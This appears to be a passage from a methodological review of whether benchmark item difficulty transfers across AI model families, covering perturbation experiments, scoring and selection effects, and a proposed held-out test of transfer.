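Averaging over more items doesn't help when a model family is weak at a whole category of requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 73% of the requirements about format, while GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B each met about 32%. A benchmark with many format requirements would rank its tasks differently for these models.

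Experiments that change one feature of a question are better evidence for shared difficulty than correlations are. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* by Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make such edits, for example changing the number of things the solver has to keep track of. Edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder lowered accuracy for 14 of 17 models, and edits meant to make them easier raised it for 16. On logic questions from BIG-bench Hard, the edits worked as intended for 15 of 16 models in one direction and all 16 in the other. The models came from several families, though all had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

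Cui and colleagues also found that about 1% of the GSM8K questions had reference answers with errors or contradictions, and that these questions were far harder than the rest. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so faulty reference answers make model families look more alike in which questions are hard for them.

### Why a gradient may shrink, flatten or reverse

A model's training data can change how steep its difficulty gradient is. Kordi and colleagues trained seven Qwen and Llama models on one difficulty group at a time. The models improved most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference in difficulty grew. Training sometimes lowered a model's score on groups of very different difficulty. If one developer trains mainly on hard problems and another mainly on easy ones, the first developer's models may well have the flatter gradient.

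Tokenisation can change which items are hard. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. This could affect how hard anagrams, letter counts or long numbers are, so a difficulty scale based on the number of letters may fit one family better than another. There is little direct evidence. Hardy found that models with larger token vocabularies graded written answers better, up to a point, but those models may also differ in other ways.

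Post-training may matter as well, since the gradient that Jia and Mu measured was much flatter on a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The effect of the required output format is easier to test. Wu and colleagues found that asking for lists with one item per line changed the difficulty ranking of the 12 tasks more than asking for brevity or dropping the step-by-step instruction did. The ranking under the list format had an average correlation of 0.81 with the rankings from other prompts, compared with 0.93 for each of the other two changes. A family that breaks the format mainly in long answers will therefore seem to have a steeper difficulty gradient.

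Floor and ceiling effects can shrink a gradient in percentage points, as with Qwen3 32B here and probably BLOOM on addition. They can also make an intended change in difficulty appear to go the wrong way. In Cui and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the three models that didn't get worse on the harder questions had all scored below 15% on the originals, so they had little room to fall. Floor effects can also create false agreement. On 36% of the tasks that Xu and colleagues analysed, all 14 models failed, so those tasks look equally hard for every family. Better models might differ on which of them are hard.

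A reversal can also come from the scoring rule. Some *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tasks have strict conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, and an attempt that breaks one scores zero however good the rest of the work is. Vrdoljak and colleagues' clearest example is a task in which the models had to change how Asynq, a library for queuing jobs, handles cancellation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose overall score was less than half of Opus 5.5's, averaged 75.6%. Opus 5.5's zeros are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the task was hard for it.

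### When one model's scores define difficulty

An evaluator can also create a difference between gradients by using one model's results to decide which items are hard. Suppose models A and B have normally distributed item scores, each with a standard deviation of 1. The top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution average 1.09 standard deviations above and below the mean, so if A's scores define the easiest and hardest thirds of the items, the gap between those thirds is 2.18 for A. For B, the expected gap is 2.18 times the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.42, that gap is 0.92, so B's gradient looks less than half as steep as A's.

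The result flips if B's scores define the thirds. With the spread of scores that Vrdoljak and colleagues report, the gaps for their two leading models would be roughly these, in percentage points:

| Model whose scores define the thirds | Gap for Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 61 |

Both rows come from the same attempts at the same 100 tasks, but an evaluator who saw only the first might conclude that Astra handles hard tasks better, while one who saw only the second might conclude that Opus 5.5 does.

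Selection can also change which model scores higher. In the A and B example, a benchmark containing only the third of tasks hardest for A would lower A's average by 1.09 standard deviations and B's by 0.46, so B would appear to lead by 0.63 even if the two were equal on the full set.

Keeping only tasks that a model can solve has the opposite effect. A second part of *COMPLEXIF* covers requirements such as tone or audience, which LLM judges assess. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in at least one of up to eight tries. Opus 4.6 then scored highest on this part, with 76.5% against 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that lead may come from the filter, which removed tasks that Gemini might have solved but Opus couldn't.

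Measuring difficulty by human time or the number of requirements avoids the circularity in the A and B example, but it doesn't bring back tasks that a filter has already removed.

### A test of transfer

Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on the ten difficulty groups, which they had estimated without any Qwen3 models. Accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones. This is good evidence that a broad order of difficulty carries over to new models. It is weaker evidence that the order carries over to a new family, because the leaderboard probably included earlier Qwen models and many models built on them. Each group also contained at least 75 items, so the group results could hide a good deal of disagreement about individual items.

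A stricter test would use several wordings and keep the second family out until the end:

1. The evaluator runs family A on every item in several wordings and uses half of the wordings to put the items in order and divide them into difficulty levels.
2. The other half of the wordings provides A's gradient across those levels. Using new results here keeps the selection effect from exaggerating A's slope.
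3. The evaluator runs family B on a small random sample of items to estimate its overall ability, then predicts its success at each level, assuming that B has A's slope.
4. B attempts the remaining items in the second set of wordings, and the evaluator compares its results with the predictions.
5. The evaluator repeats the test with A and B swapped.

If the predictions are accurate at every difficulty level, the gradient has carried over, even if B is much stronger or weaker overall. If they are too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other, B's performance changes with difficulty at a different rate than predicted. If they are accurate for each level but wrong for many individual items, only broad difficulty carries over between the families.

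The second step also provides a fair baseline for the comparison. *Measured or Real?* found that results from one prompt configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65. At that reliability, a gap of 2.18 under the wording that defined the thirds would shrink to about 1.42 under a new wording, even for the same model. If B's gap is also about 1.42, the change of family made no difference. If B's gap is 0.92, the change of family accounts for roughly 0.5 of the drop from 2.18, and the change of wording accounts for the rest.

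Wu and colleagues' data suggest that changing the model alters the order of tasks more than rewording the prompt does. For a given model, the orders of the 12 tasks under six prompts had an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 between models under the standard prompt. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompt test used only the largest problem size and the comparison between models used all ten.
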